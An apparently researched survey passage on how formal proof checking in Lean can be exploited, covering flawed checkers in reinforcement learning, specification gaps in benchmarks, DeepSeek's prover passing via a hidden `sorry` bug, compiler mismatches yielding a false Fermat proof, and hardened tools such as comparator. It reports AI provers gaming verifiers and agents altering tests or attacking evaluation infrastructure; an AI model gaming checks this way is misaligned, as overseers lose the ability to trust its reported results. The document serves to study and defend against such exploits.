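Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared exact and flawed checkers in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They had a small language model name which features of a request mattered to an access-control program's decision to allow or block it. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so the researchers could compute the correct answers. They trained copies of the model for 150 steps, some against a checker that used these correct answers and others against flawed versions of that checker.

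One flawed checker tested only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, and ignored extra ones. The model learned to pad its list, and in one late example it named eight features where three were enough. By the end, this checker's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. When the exact score was the reward instead, the true score rose to an average of 0.871 over two runs. Training with the flawed checker also did harm in all ten replications, though the amount varied a lot.

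That checker was an ordinary program that tested too little, not a neural network, and a language-model judge in the same experiment did no harm. The outcome depended on whether the model could find and use a checker's errors, and a handwritten program can have such errors too. A checker is therefore "exact" only if it tests the right thing and has no bugs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, ranks learned verifiers below programs because their soundness is "empirical rather than guaranteed". A kernel's soundness is also empirical unless its code has been proved correct.

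For a kernel, the probability that n independent attempts include at least one exploit follows the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, and stays at zero if the kernel has no bugs. If the kernel has a very rare exploit, with ε = 10⁻⁹, a million attempts have a 0.1% chance of finding it, and a billion attempts have a 63% chance.

The table compares this kernel with the earlier learned grader whose true gain peaks at 1,000 attempts. The learned grader's column extrapolates the best-of-n formula far beyond 60,000 attempts, the most anyone has tested it on, so only the column's general shape matters.

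| Attempts | Learned grader: true gain as a share of its peak | Kernel with ε = 10⁻⁹: chance that no exploit has turned up |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.9999% |
| 1 million | 78% | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 32% | 37% |
| 10 billion | 13% | 0.005% |

The two columns look similar but measure different things. The learned grader gets a little worse with each step down the table. Until someone finds the first exploit in a kernel, every proof it has accepted is a valid proof of its formal statement, so a kernel is never "37% reliable" in the way a grader can be. If that exploit yields a proof of `False`, every statement becomes provable at once.

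### Warning signs

A gradual decline is at least visible. During training, MiniMax could see proofs getting longer and openings converging, and it could compare its grader with another one. A kernel with a hidden bug shows no comparable trend, because all the proofs it accepts are valid until one exploits the bug.

A clean record also gives only a loose bound on ε. If a million independent attempts produce no exploit, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that ε is below about three in a million, which is 3,000 times larger than 10⁻⁹. The kernel in the table would pass such a test 999 times out of 1,000, but would still probably fail within the first billion attempts.

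Learned graders can fail abruptly too. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random grading errors mostly just slow training, while errors that the model can learn to trigger may lead to a plateau or a collapse. In one case, a judge tended to approve anything that began like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". A phrase that gets almost any answer approved is the learned grader's nearest equivalent to a proof of `False`. In another case, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers.

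So learned graders can also fail suddenly. Kernels differ more in how reliable they are before they fail. MiniMax's grader was already passing some bad proofs early in training, and its developers could only try to keep the number down. A kernel that nobody has exploited has passed no bad proofs, and it never will if it has no bugs.

### When the searcher has skill

A fixed ε assumes a searcher that neither learns from its attempts nor targets exploits, so the figures above understate the risk of relying on a flawed kernel. If a stronger model raises ε from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, the probability of finding an exploit in a million attempts rises from 0.1% to 99.995%.

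The curves for learned graders have the same weakness. Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised its grader no more than one with 1.2 billion. But they tested only those two sizes, and warned that their laws might stop holding once models could deliberately manipulate a grader. Ability seems to matter even without deliberate manipulation. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier, working without a reference answer, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

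Training can also raise ε after a single accidental exploit. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model tries sixteen times to prove a theorem it cannot prove, and one attempt passes through a kernel bug. The average reward is 1/16, so the passing attempt gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, while each failure gets about −0.26. The update therefore pushes the model strongly towards the attempt that used the bug. After enough of these updates, an exploit that began with a one-in-a-billion chance can become the model's usual way of passing.

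## The case that the formal statement stays open to exploitation

Even if Lean's kernel had no bugs, a valid proof of the wrong statement would still be an exploit. A specification gap is a difference between what a formal statement means in Lean and what its author meant by it. Hardening the kernel cannot close such a gap, because the kernel correctly accepts the proof.

### Four kinds of gap

A theorem with contradictory hypotheses is vacuously true, whatever its conclusion, because nothing satisfies the hypotheses. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. The problem is about an infinite word that repeats with minimal period N. The Lean version expressed "minimal" by requiring that no natural number below N be a period. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and every word has period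 0, since shifting it by zero places leaves it unchanged. No word could meet the requirement, so a model proved the theorem in a few lines without doing any combinatorics. CombiBench's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

A definition can also mean something other than its name suggests. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of them open research problems. One of its definitions was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean assigns every polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients above the degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial met the original definition, so any claim about all such polynomials could be proved, for example that they all have seventeen roots.

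Ordinary arithmetic symbols can cause the same trouble. When a subtraction of natural numbers would give a negative result, Lean returns 0, so 2 − 3 is 0. A problem in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. M contains 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. N contains all of these and also 1, so M lies inside N. In the Lean version, b² − 4b becomes 0 for b = 1, 2 and 3, so N starts at 5. N now lies inside M, and the formal statement is false.

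Leaving a condition out of a theorem's conclusion can make the theorem much easier to prove. One textbook exercise is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest possible subgroup whose size is a power of p.) As Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out, the Lean version didn't require p to be prime or to divide 312. With p = 1, the subgroup containing only the identity qualifies, and it is always normal. Leaving out a *hypothesis* makes a theorem harder, because it then has to cover more cases, and may make it false. A competition problem about the midpoints between 997 points became false when the Lean version omitted the requirement that the points be distinct. If all 997 are the same point, there is only one midpoint.

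In these examples, whoever wrote the statement made a mistake. The prover can also create a gap by changing what a symbol means. Rute showed that if a file redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication, Lean will accept a one-line proof that 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel had correctly checked that 1 × 0 = 0. Lean's build, lean4checker and the list of axioms gave no warning, and when Rute printed the theorem it still read 1 + 0 = 0. Comparing the submission with a trusted copy of the statement, as comparator does, catches this trick but not the mistakes in the earlier examples, because the trusted copy contains them too.

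### How common the gaps are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited 13 released versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks (miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench), with about 10,000 problems in all. They wrote programs that look for risky patterns in each statement. When a program finds a subtraction a − b of natural numbers, for example, it tries to prove from the hypotheses that b is at most a, and reports the subtraction only if the proof attempt fails. Other programs search for counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and undeclared assumptions.

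The audit produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of them, the programs also certified mechanically that something was wrong, for instance by finding values that refute the theorem.

The audit doesn't show that half of the problems are broken, because one problem can trigger several warnings, and it recounts the many problems that versions of the same benchmark share. Some warnings are also false alarms. The team labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged 42 to be real. Of the 398 certified findings, 199 are axioms in ProverBench's files, which a solver could cite instead of proving anything. But the programs can't detect most differences in meaning, so the true number of faults could be higher than 398.

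Judging these differences is hard even for auditors. One of the paper's main examples of a missing hypothesis is a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version doesn't require the vector space to be finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call that hypothesis essential. But given Lean's axiom of choice, the result holds in every vector space, so the Lean theorem is true and more general than the exercise.

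The team also tested how the defects affect benchmark scores, using 20 problems that certified defects had made unprovable. Two AI provers solved none of them. After the team corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two, so the defects had been lowering their scores slightly. Repairing weakened statements in ProofNet instead reduced the provers' pass rates. An earlier human audit, *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), also found statements that were easier than the original problems, often because someone had dropped part of the question or added a helpful assumption.

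An unprovable statement wastes the prover's time but never leads to a false result, so only a weakened statement can be exploited. *Formal Conjectures* checked 100 statements from its collection and found 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven of these had shifted slightly in meaning but were still at least as hard as intended, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended.

### What more search does to a weak statement

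A rate of three weak statements in a hundred understates the risk on hard problems, because search returns only the statements it can prove, and those are disproportionately the weak ones.

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 open conjectures and can prove 30 of them only in a weakened Lean version, plus 1% of the other 970. It then returns about 40 accepted proofs, and 30 of them don't settle the conjecture people care about. The 100 audited statements came from solved problems and simple tests, so the 3% used here is only an illustration. *Formal Conjectures* reports a similar pattern in practice. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean prover, regularly tries to prove and disprove statements in the collection, and people who inspect its successes find mostly mistakes in the statements. The maintainers have fixed 291 such mistakes so far. In 252 of these, the formalizer had mistranslated a clear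 and correct informal statement.

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran a more capable agent on 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. On two of them, it found proofs that relied on a particular reading of the word "density". One problem was whether a certain set of whole numbers has positive density. The *natural* density of a set is the limit, as n grows, of the share of numbers up to n that belong to it, though this limit may not exist. The *lower* density always exists, and is roughly the smallest share that keeps recurring. One can prove that a set has no positive natural density by showing that the share has no limit. Proving that its lower density is zero can be much harder, because it requires showing that the share keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero. After the agent's proof, people amended the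 problem to specify lower density, and the agent solved that version too.

Sometimes it's unclear how much a gap between the formal statement and the intended problem mattered. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the AI system Aristotle resolved Erdős problem 124 by exploiting a formulation weaker than Erdős intended. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Both accounts can be right, since a statement may have one harmless flaw and another that matters.

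A specification gap usually does less damage than a kernel bug that allows a proof of `False`, because a weak statement compromises only itself and whatever people build on it. A gap in a shared definition is worse, because it affects every theorem that uses the definition. But gaps are easier to exploit than kernel bugs, because a model can do it just by proving the statement it is given, without studying the kernel's source code or even detecting the gap.

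### Models that list answers instead of finding a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a checker works correctly but tests less than its designers wanted. Each of its 1,000 tasks describes trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a general logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker tests whether the rule gives the right label to every train in the task.

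A model can pass this test without finding any rule, by writing "train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound" and so on, and some models did. GPT-5 once produced a subtler version, which had the form of a general rule but named particular cars.

Helff and colleagues detected these shortcuts by checking each answer again after renaming all the trains and cars. Colours and other properties stayed the same, so the logical structure of the task didn't change. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of trains fails because its names no longer refer to anything. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check and failed the second.

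The table gives results for OpenAI models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, apparently all trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. "Hard" refers to the 250 most complex tasks.

| Model | Hard tasks really solved | Shortcuts on hard tasks | Shortcuts on all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
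| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |

On hard tasks, about 96% of GPT-5 nano's answers that passed the original check were shortcuts. This fits the earlier formula for the share of exploits, ε / (ε + t), which gives a high share when real solutions are rare. With more effort, GPT-5 mini produced more shortcuts but also solved many more hard tasks without them.

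Models without this kind of training took no shortcuts. Two facts weaken this comparison. Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and OLMo-3 took no shortcuts despite having had the training. OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, took a few.

Their controlled experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one against the original checker and one against the checker that renames objects. With the original checker, the model's reward and its score after renaming diverged around step 250, and the reward ended about 3.5 points higher (out of 10). With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment was one pair of runs on one type of puzzle and did not involve Lean. Still, it shows that training can teach a model to exploit an incomplete specification even when the checker has no bugs,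 and that completing the specification can remove the incentive.

### A proved program and the faults outside its theorem

As Paulson noted, the formal statement is a bigger worry in fields such as computer security than in pure mathematics. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me, April 2026) described a test of lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. Ten AI agents had written the program and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

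This theorem would hold even for a "compressor" and a "decompressor" that both leave the data unchanged, though other lean-zip proofs cover the compression format itself. The theorem also applies only to files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and an attacker would send some other file.

The blogger told a Claude agent to look for faults in a compression library, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of odd or damaged inputs. About 105 million runs found no memory errors in the verified code.

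They found two faults elsewhere. The part of lean-zip that reads archive files didn't check the size claimed in a file's header against the real size, so a tiny file could exhaust the program's memory and crash it. Nobody had proved anything about that part. This was a specification gap of the simplest kind, because nobody had written down what the archive reader should do with a header that gave the wrong size. The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. When a program requested memory, the runtime added some space for its own use without checking that the total was still in range. That fault belongs to the trusted base, and a better theorem about compression wouldn't have prevented it.

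### Why a program can't settle what the author meant

A second checker given only the formal statement cannot reliably tell whether it matches its author's intention. Two people can write the same statement and mean different things by it, and the checker would have to treat both cases alike.

This happened with problem 57 on a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green, which asks whether two spaces of functions are the same. Tsoukalas and colleagues used an agent to solve the problem for real-valued functions. They learned only by asking Green that he had meant complex-valued functions. The team then found a likely counterexample to that version by numerical search, and the agent proved that it worked.

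Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) make a stronger claim in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They argue that faithful translation requires resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, and that doing so is harder than the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. The Σ₁ and Π₁ statements from earlier are the bottom of an infinite hierarchy, in which each higher level allows one more alternation between "for some" and "for all". Bastounis and colleagues place the translation problem above every level. Like Turing's theorem, this rules out a method that works for all texts, but it doesn't make any particular text hard to translate, and some statements, such as "there are infinitely many primes", are easy to formalize.

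They also show that people can trust a correct Lean proof for the wrong reason. They gave a chatbot a false argument for a true inequality about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the chatbot to turn the argument into Lean, it quietly used the right factors, and Lean accepted the result, so the Lean proof was valid even though the written argument was wrong.

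Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result is weaker because it needs m + 5. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem. They argue that referees still need to read the paper because the code doesn't verify every lemma in it.

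### The reply that people can check statements

Defenders of formal proof can accept all of this and still argue that statements are much easier to check than proofs. A proof may run to a million lines, while its statement often takes only a few. So the people who commission the proof can write the statement themselves before any search begins, and concentrate their effort on it.

They can also test a definition by trying to prove a sanity lemma, a simple fact that should follow if the definition means what its author thinks. For the polynomials with odd coefficients, trying to prove that 1 + x qualifies would have exposed the mistake at once. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 test statements of this sort and another 608 that establish basic properties of new definitions, together making up 36% of the collection.

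Tsoukalas and colleagues required such tests when they used the AI model Gemini to translate 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, their agent had to prove that the first few terms of the sequence agreed with the Lean definition. People then reviewed the results and confirmed 44 proofs of correctly formalized conjectures that nobody had proved before.

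A theorem is vacuous if its hypotheses contradict each other. One example that satisfies them all rules this out, and Lean can check the example. Anyone who had looked for such an example in the problem about periodic words would have failed and might have wondered why. No similar test can show that a definition matches its author's intention, because a wrong definition may agree with the right one on every example anyone tries.

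Another safeguard is for two people to formalize the same problem separately and then try to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. If they can't, at least one version should be rechecked. This works best when the two people make different mistakes. If the source says only "density", both may choose natural density, and the equivalence proof will succeed even if the author meant another kind.

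It also helps if someone wrote the statement before anybody had a proof to defend. People used existing statements from the *Formal Conjectures* collection to confirm a counterexample to the long-standing Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem, another long-standing question. OpenAI also used the collection's statement for its Navier–Stokes theorem, changing only notation and other technical details. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10¹⁴* (2026) copies the collection's definition of a "powerful" number (one in which every prime factor appears at least twice) character for character. That definition counts 0 and 1 as powerful, which is slightly odd but doesn't affect a conjecture about three powerful numbers in a row, since 2 isn't powerful. Because the paper keeps the definition unchanged, readers don't have to trust a new translation.

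Provers can also help find errors in formal statements. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes a system that received a badly translated number theory problem and proved its negation, which alerted people to the error. More search therefore helps people check statements as well as exploit them, provided somebody reads the surprising results. In *h1* (2026), an AI prover settled eight conjectures, two of them only after their statements were corrected.

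### Where reading the statement stops being enough

This reply works well for a conjecture about whole numbers, but less well when a short statement depends on a long chain of definitions. In the *Formal Conjectures* collection, Hartshorne's conjecture from algebraic geometry takes only a few lines of Lean, but those lines use vector bundles, projective space, rank and splitting. To know what the statement means, a reader has to understand how Lean defines each of these, and the definitions they depend on.

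Errors can hide in definitions several layers beneath the formal statement. One Erdős problem asks about dividing a group into non-overlapping pieces of different sizes. The formalizer used a library concept called a partition. Despite the name, for subgroups the library requires the pieces to *generate* the whole group, not to cover it, so elements can be missing from every piece.

AI reviewers can read long chains of definitions, but they raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked models to look for six kinds of error in 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2, in its reasoning mode, caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its reports were correct. People can use the reports to decide where to look first, but they still have to check them. Experts are also scarce. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a benchmark of 68 problems, 50 from the *Formal Conjectures*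 collection and 18 formalized by AI. Epoch AI's researchers reviewed those 18 but warned that they weren't Lean experts and that errors might remain.

The problem is harder when AI writes the statement as well as the proof. With a fixed statement, search can exploit only the gaps that are already there. If the system can also choose its definitions, and its reward depends on getting a proof accepted, it can make the task easier by weakening them. This can happen without any intent, because training will favour drafts with weaker definitions if they pass more often.

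*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes how such errors build up when AI agents translate a whole textbook. In one case, an agent kept failing to complete a proof and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or an earlier definition was wrong. Agents that inherited a false statement tended to work around it instead of repairing it. Later results then depended on the workarounds, and people had to undo the whole chain. Some definitions were so loose that the theorems about them became trivial, and the only sign of the problem was that the proofs went unusually smoothly.

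Reviewers catch some of these mistakes. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an AI agent formalized a human proof in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and left no gaps in its own proofs. But it had introduced assumptions about a constant before defining it, so a later user could have substituted something for which the assumptions were false and derived a contradiction. The agent hadn't used the flaw, and every proof had passed Isabelle's checks. A human review found the flaw, and the agent fixed it in the next round.

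## The case that the software around the kernel stays open to exploitation

Even with a perfect kernel and a perfect formal statement, a checking procedure can accept something that isn't a proof. The kernel may never receive the theorem, or may receive a different one, or another program may report that the kernel accepted a proof when it didn't. The software around the kernel is an obvious place for an attacker to start, because it is much larger than the kernel and its developers wrote most of it for honest users. In 2025, a model trained on Lean's verdicts found a way to exploit this software.

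### How DeepSeek's prover passed without proving

In April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a Lean prover in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that during reinforcement learning, each proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. The large model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from an undergraduate mathematics competition, far more than any earlier prover. The small model solved 13 that the large one missed. The paper reports this result under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning" and notes that the small model repeatedly used library facts about cardinal numbers that the large one never used.

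The scores already looked odd. The small model solved 23 Putnam problems when it wrote proofs straight away but only 11 when it reasoned first, although reasoning first helped it on every other benchmark in the paper.

A day after the release, Wang Jingting pointed out on Lean's forum, in the thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), that neither of the two sample proofs in the paper's appendix seemed to prove anything substantial. Both relied on `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for lemmas that might fit and lists them for the user. If no lemma closes the gap, the tactic fills it with `sorry` so that the user can continue, and Lean normally prints a warning.

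In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, that warning could disappear. The tactic labelled its gap as the result of an error that Lean had already reported, although Lean had reported none, and Lean then suppressed further messages about the theorem. If the proof also contained a certain technical fault, which the facts about cardinal numbers happened to introduce, Lean didn't record the theorem at all, but the build still finished without an error. DeepSeek's pipeline apparently treated the absence of messages as success and didn't check that the theorem existed.

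Huajian Xin, who had worked on DeepSeek's previous prover, said that its checker relied on warning messages and that the new one probably did too. He had never seen the older model use `apply?`. If he is right about the checker, the weakness existed throughout the older model's training, but only the newer model learned to exploit it.

Outsiders took several days to work out what had happened. One of them reran all of DeepSeek's published solutions to the miniF2F benchmark and at first reported no problems, because his tool depended on the same missing warning. Others then found a non-proof among the 439 solutions. GasStationManager adapted SafeVerify to the old version of Lean and ran it overnight. SafeVerify reported that theorem as "not found in submission" and passed all the others, though one needed a machine with more memory.

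The forum identified three non-proofs, one in miniF2F and two in PutnamBench. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, ran SafeVerify on the 49 proofs behind DeepSeek's headline result, and all of them passed. But he noticed that two of the formal statements were much easier than intended. After he corrected them, DeepSeek's official total fell to 47 out of 657, so the drop came from specification gaps, not from the software bug.

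A revised version of the paper, from the summer of 2025, reported that the small model had exploited the bug on several Putnam problems but the large model hadn't. GasStationManager suspected the large model as well, because the faulty miniF2F solution had disappeared from the published files and the large model's score on one group of validation problems had dropped from 18 out of 18 to 17. This is weak evidence because, according to the original paper, an earlier pipeline built around a 7-billion-parameter prover had already solved that whole group, so a small model may well have written the faulty proof.

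Patrick Massot objected on the forum when Rute described the episode as if Lean itself were unsound. The kernel had never accepted these theorems, and Massot thought the main fault lay in a pipeline that didn't check whether the kernel had accepted them. Still, as Rute wrote a few days later, people had believed that only metaprogramming could make a theorem skip the kernel, but an everyday tactic had done it. Rute worried that the next such bug might involve a powerful automatic tactic, whose very short proofs nobody would find suspicious.

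### The same trick a year later

Lean's developers fixed this bug in stages. According to tests in Jiang's thread, theorems stopped vanishing silently after Lean 4.12.0. In Lean 4.15.0 the theorem existed but depended on `sorry`, which the axiom report would reveal. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the bug affected versions before 4.20.0.

Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, used Lean 4.15.0 to test a new search method on the small DeepSeek model and two other provers. In their method, the model proposes intermediate steps, which form a tree, and then attempts complete proofs from each branch. Branches whose attempts compile score higher and so attract more of the later attempts. The software that compiled the proofs also scanned them for `sorry`. Bodla and Yang then ran the axiom report on every proof that had passed, and threw out those that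 still relied on `sorry`. These are the DeepSeek model's results on 659 Putnam problems:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems that passed | Passed only through a hidden `sorry` | Left after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Without the audit, four times as many plain attempts would seem to have solved five more problems. They really solved one more.

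Bodla and Yang don't blame the tree search for the exploits, although it favours whatever compiles, and their figures support this view. At 128 attempts, fakes made up 44% of the passes with plain sampling and 43% with tree search, so the search mostly found more real and fake proofs alike. These figures come from single runs. The other two provers produced no such fakes, and neither did the DeepSeek model on two physics benchmarks.

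Bodla and Yang call for "kernel-level" auditing, but their own check was weaker. They added the command that prints the axioms to the end of the file containing the untrusted proof. This caught this trick, but code earlier in a file can change what the command prints.

### Code that runs during the check

Tactics and new notation are programs that Lean runs while it reads a file, so opening the file in an editor is enough to run them. They can do whatever the user's account can do, including changing other files. A hostile proof could alter the user's copy of Lean so that it accepts any proof from then on. Lean's manual warns that once an attacker has compromised a system in this way, "no further meaningful checks are possible." Carneiro pointed out in Rute's discussion that a checker can trigger hostile code just by loading a file that the submission imports.

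In May 2025, Thomas Zhu thought a model was very unlikely to attack the checking program through the operating system, because the model's training data contained no examples of this. Alex Meiburg replied that AI agents had already been caught altering tests they couldn't pass. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked the infrastructure around their evaluation, according to an investigation by the independent evaluator METR (August 2026).

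The axiom report is also ordinary software. While investigating the DeepSeek proofs, Zhu found a separate bug in Lean 4.19.0, which had begun to process proofs in parallel. Lean rejected a faulty theorem with an error message but still entered it in one of its two sets of records. The axiom report checked the other set, where the theorem was missing, and listed the theorem as depending on no axioms. Anyone who read both messages would have noticed the problem. But Zhu pointed out that people had used this report to vouch for well-known results, including AlphaProof's, and expected it to be correct. Lean's developers soon fixed the bug.

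### Trusting the compiler

Some proofs consist mainly of a long calculation. The kernel can do the calculation by unfolding definitions, but this is slow. If the user writes `native_decide`, Lean instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and records the answer as an axiom. This adds Lean's compiler and the C compiler beneath it to the trusted base.

Native evaluation also requires trusting every replacement where a programmer has told Lean to run faster code instead of a definition. Niels Voss wrote in Rute's discussion that Lean contains hundreds of these replacements and that nothing tracks them the way the axiom report tracks axioms. If the faster code gives a different answer from the definition, a user can prove one answer by ordinary evaluation and the other by native evaluation, and so derive `False`.

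In 2026, the security company Trail of Bits found a mismatch between a definition and its compiled code in Lean's own library. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that extracts part of a string. If the part starts at an extremely large position, the definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Lean could therefore prove by ordinary evaluation that the result was empty, and by native evaluation that it wasn't. Anthropic's genuine formal proof of Fermat's last theorem takes 13 million lines. With this contradiction, the theorem followed in a few lines, and Lean showed its usual blue ticks beside them.

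The bug was outside the kernel. The proof relied on an extra axiom asserting the compiled result, and the axiom report listed that axiom. Trail of Bits found the mismatch while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6. The mismatch affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part about three hours after the bug report and removed the rest of the mismatch within five days.

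Lean's manual tells users to look for an axiom called `Lean.trustCompiler`, but the report on the false Fermat proof listed an extra axiom named after the theorem itself. A filter that blocks the old name would miss the new one, but permitting only the three standard axioms catches both.

Such a filter also rejects legitimate proofs whose calculations are too slow for the kernel. The manual considers native evaluation generally trustworthy inside well-designed tactics, where the extra code is fixed and people have vetted it. This is reasonable for a colleague's proof, but an AI system that searches for anything the checker accepts can choose a calculation that the compiler gets wrong.

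### Compiled files and what lies beneath them

After processing a file, Lean saves the result in a binary format that other files can load quickly. To load the result, Lean maps the binary file into memory and follows its pointers without checking them.

In January 2026, James Hanson posted another false proof of Fermat's last theorem, in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026). The proof used a malformed number. Neither the kernel nor the checking tools tested whether it was a valid natural number, and the kernel's fast arithmetic produced contradictory results about its size. Both lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted the proof. The axiom report listed only one standard axiom, so this false proof looked cleaner than the DeepSeek or Trail of Bits examples.

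Within six hours, GasStationManager added a check to SafeVerify that rejects this example. But Henrik Böving, who wrote comparator, thought the number was a "red herring". He argued that other kinds of malformed data would almost certainly work too, and that the kernel can't check every pointer it follows. In his view, everyday Lean is a fast version for well-meaning users, and a tool for hostile input must not load these files at all.

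A checker that runs Lean's official kernel also depends on two layers of software beneath it, however carefully it handles the submission. The first is the runtime, which manages memory for every Lean program, including the kernel. It contained the overflow that the lean-zip test exposed, and Lean 4.34.0 fixed another bug in how it counts references to data. The second is the library that does arithmetic on large numbers, and older versions of it could make Lean accept false results.

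### What the stricter tools remove

Defenders of formal proof can reply that each of these fakes passed a weaker check than the best one now available. Developers have built increasingly strict tools, starting with lean4checker, which replays compiled files through the kernel. SafeVerify builds on it by comparing each theorem with a reference file and rejecting non-standard axioms. Comparator then removed the need to load untrusted compiled files.

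Böving wrote comparator for the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, with advice from the organisers of a series of AI mathematics competitions. He described it in *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025) as built "as if an OpenBSD person wrote a Lean checker", after an operating system known for its caution about security. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, it works like this:

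1. The user writes a trusted "challenge" file containing the theorem statement, and lists the axioms that a proof may use.
2. Comparator compiles the challenge in a sandbox, which restricts what the process can change on the computer, and exports the result as text.
3. It compiles the untrusted solution in a sandbox too, and exports that result in a separate sandboxed process.
4. It compares the theorem's statement in the two exports, along with every definition the statement depends on.
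5. It checks that the solution's proof uses only the permitted axioms.
6. It replays the whole solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user has switched this on, through nanoda as well.

Hostile code can run while comparator compiles the solution, but not in the process that accepts or rejects it. If the sandbox works, an attacker can at most send comparator a misleading export, which it checks like any other. Excluding sandboxing and exporting, the tool's logic was 176 lines of code in October 2025, short enough for a sceptic to read in an afternoon.

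The table shows which attacks each tool stops.

| Attack | lean4checker | SafeVerify | comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code inserts a theorem without a kernel check | yes | yes | yes |
| The theorem is missing, as in the DeepSeek case | no | yes | yes |
| The submission redefines a symbol in the theorem | no | yes | yes |
| The proof relies on a non-standard axiom, as in the Trail of Bits case | no | yes | yes, unless the user permits it |
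| The compiled file contains malformed data | no | only the known example | yes |
| Hostile code changes the computer during compilation | no | no | yes, if the sandbox holds |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues seem to be mistaken when they write that comparator does not address the `apply?` bug. The bug left no theorem in the compiled file, and Böving explained that comparator does not accept a theorem that is missing from that file.

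Outsiders' questions have also exposed gaps in comparator. In October 2025, Joseph Myers asked whether a submission could tamper with Lean's built-in definitions, some of which the kernel treats specially. Böving said a submission could change any definition that the challenge didn't use, but he thought such an attack unlikely. By July 2026, comparator always compared the built-in definitions that the kernel treats specially, whether or not the challenge used them.

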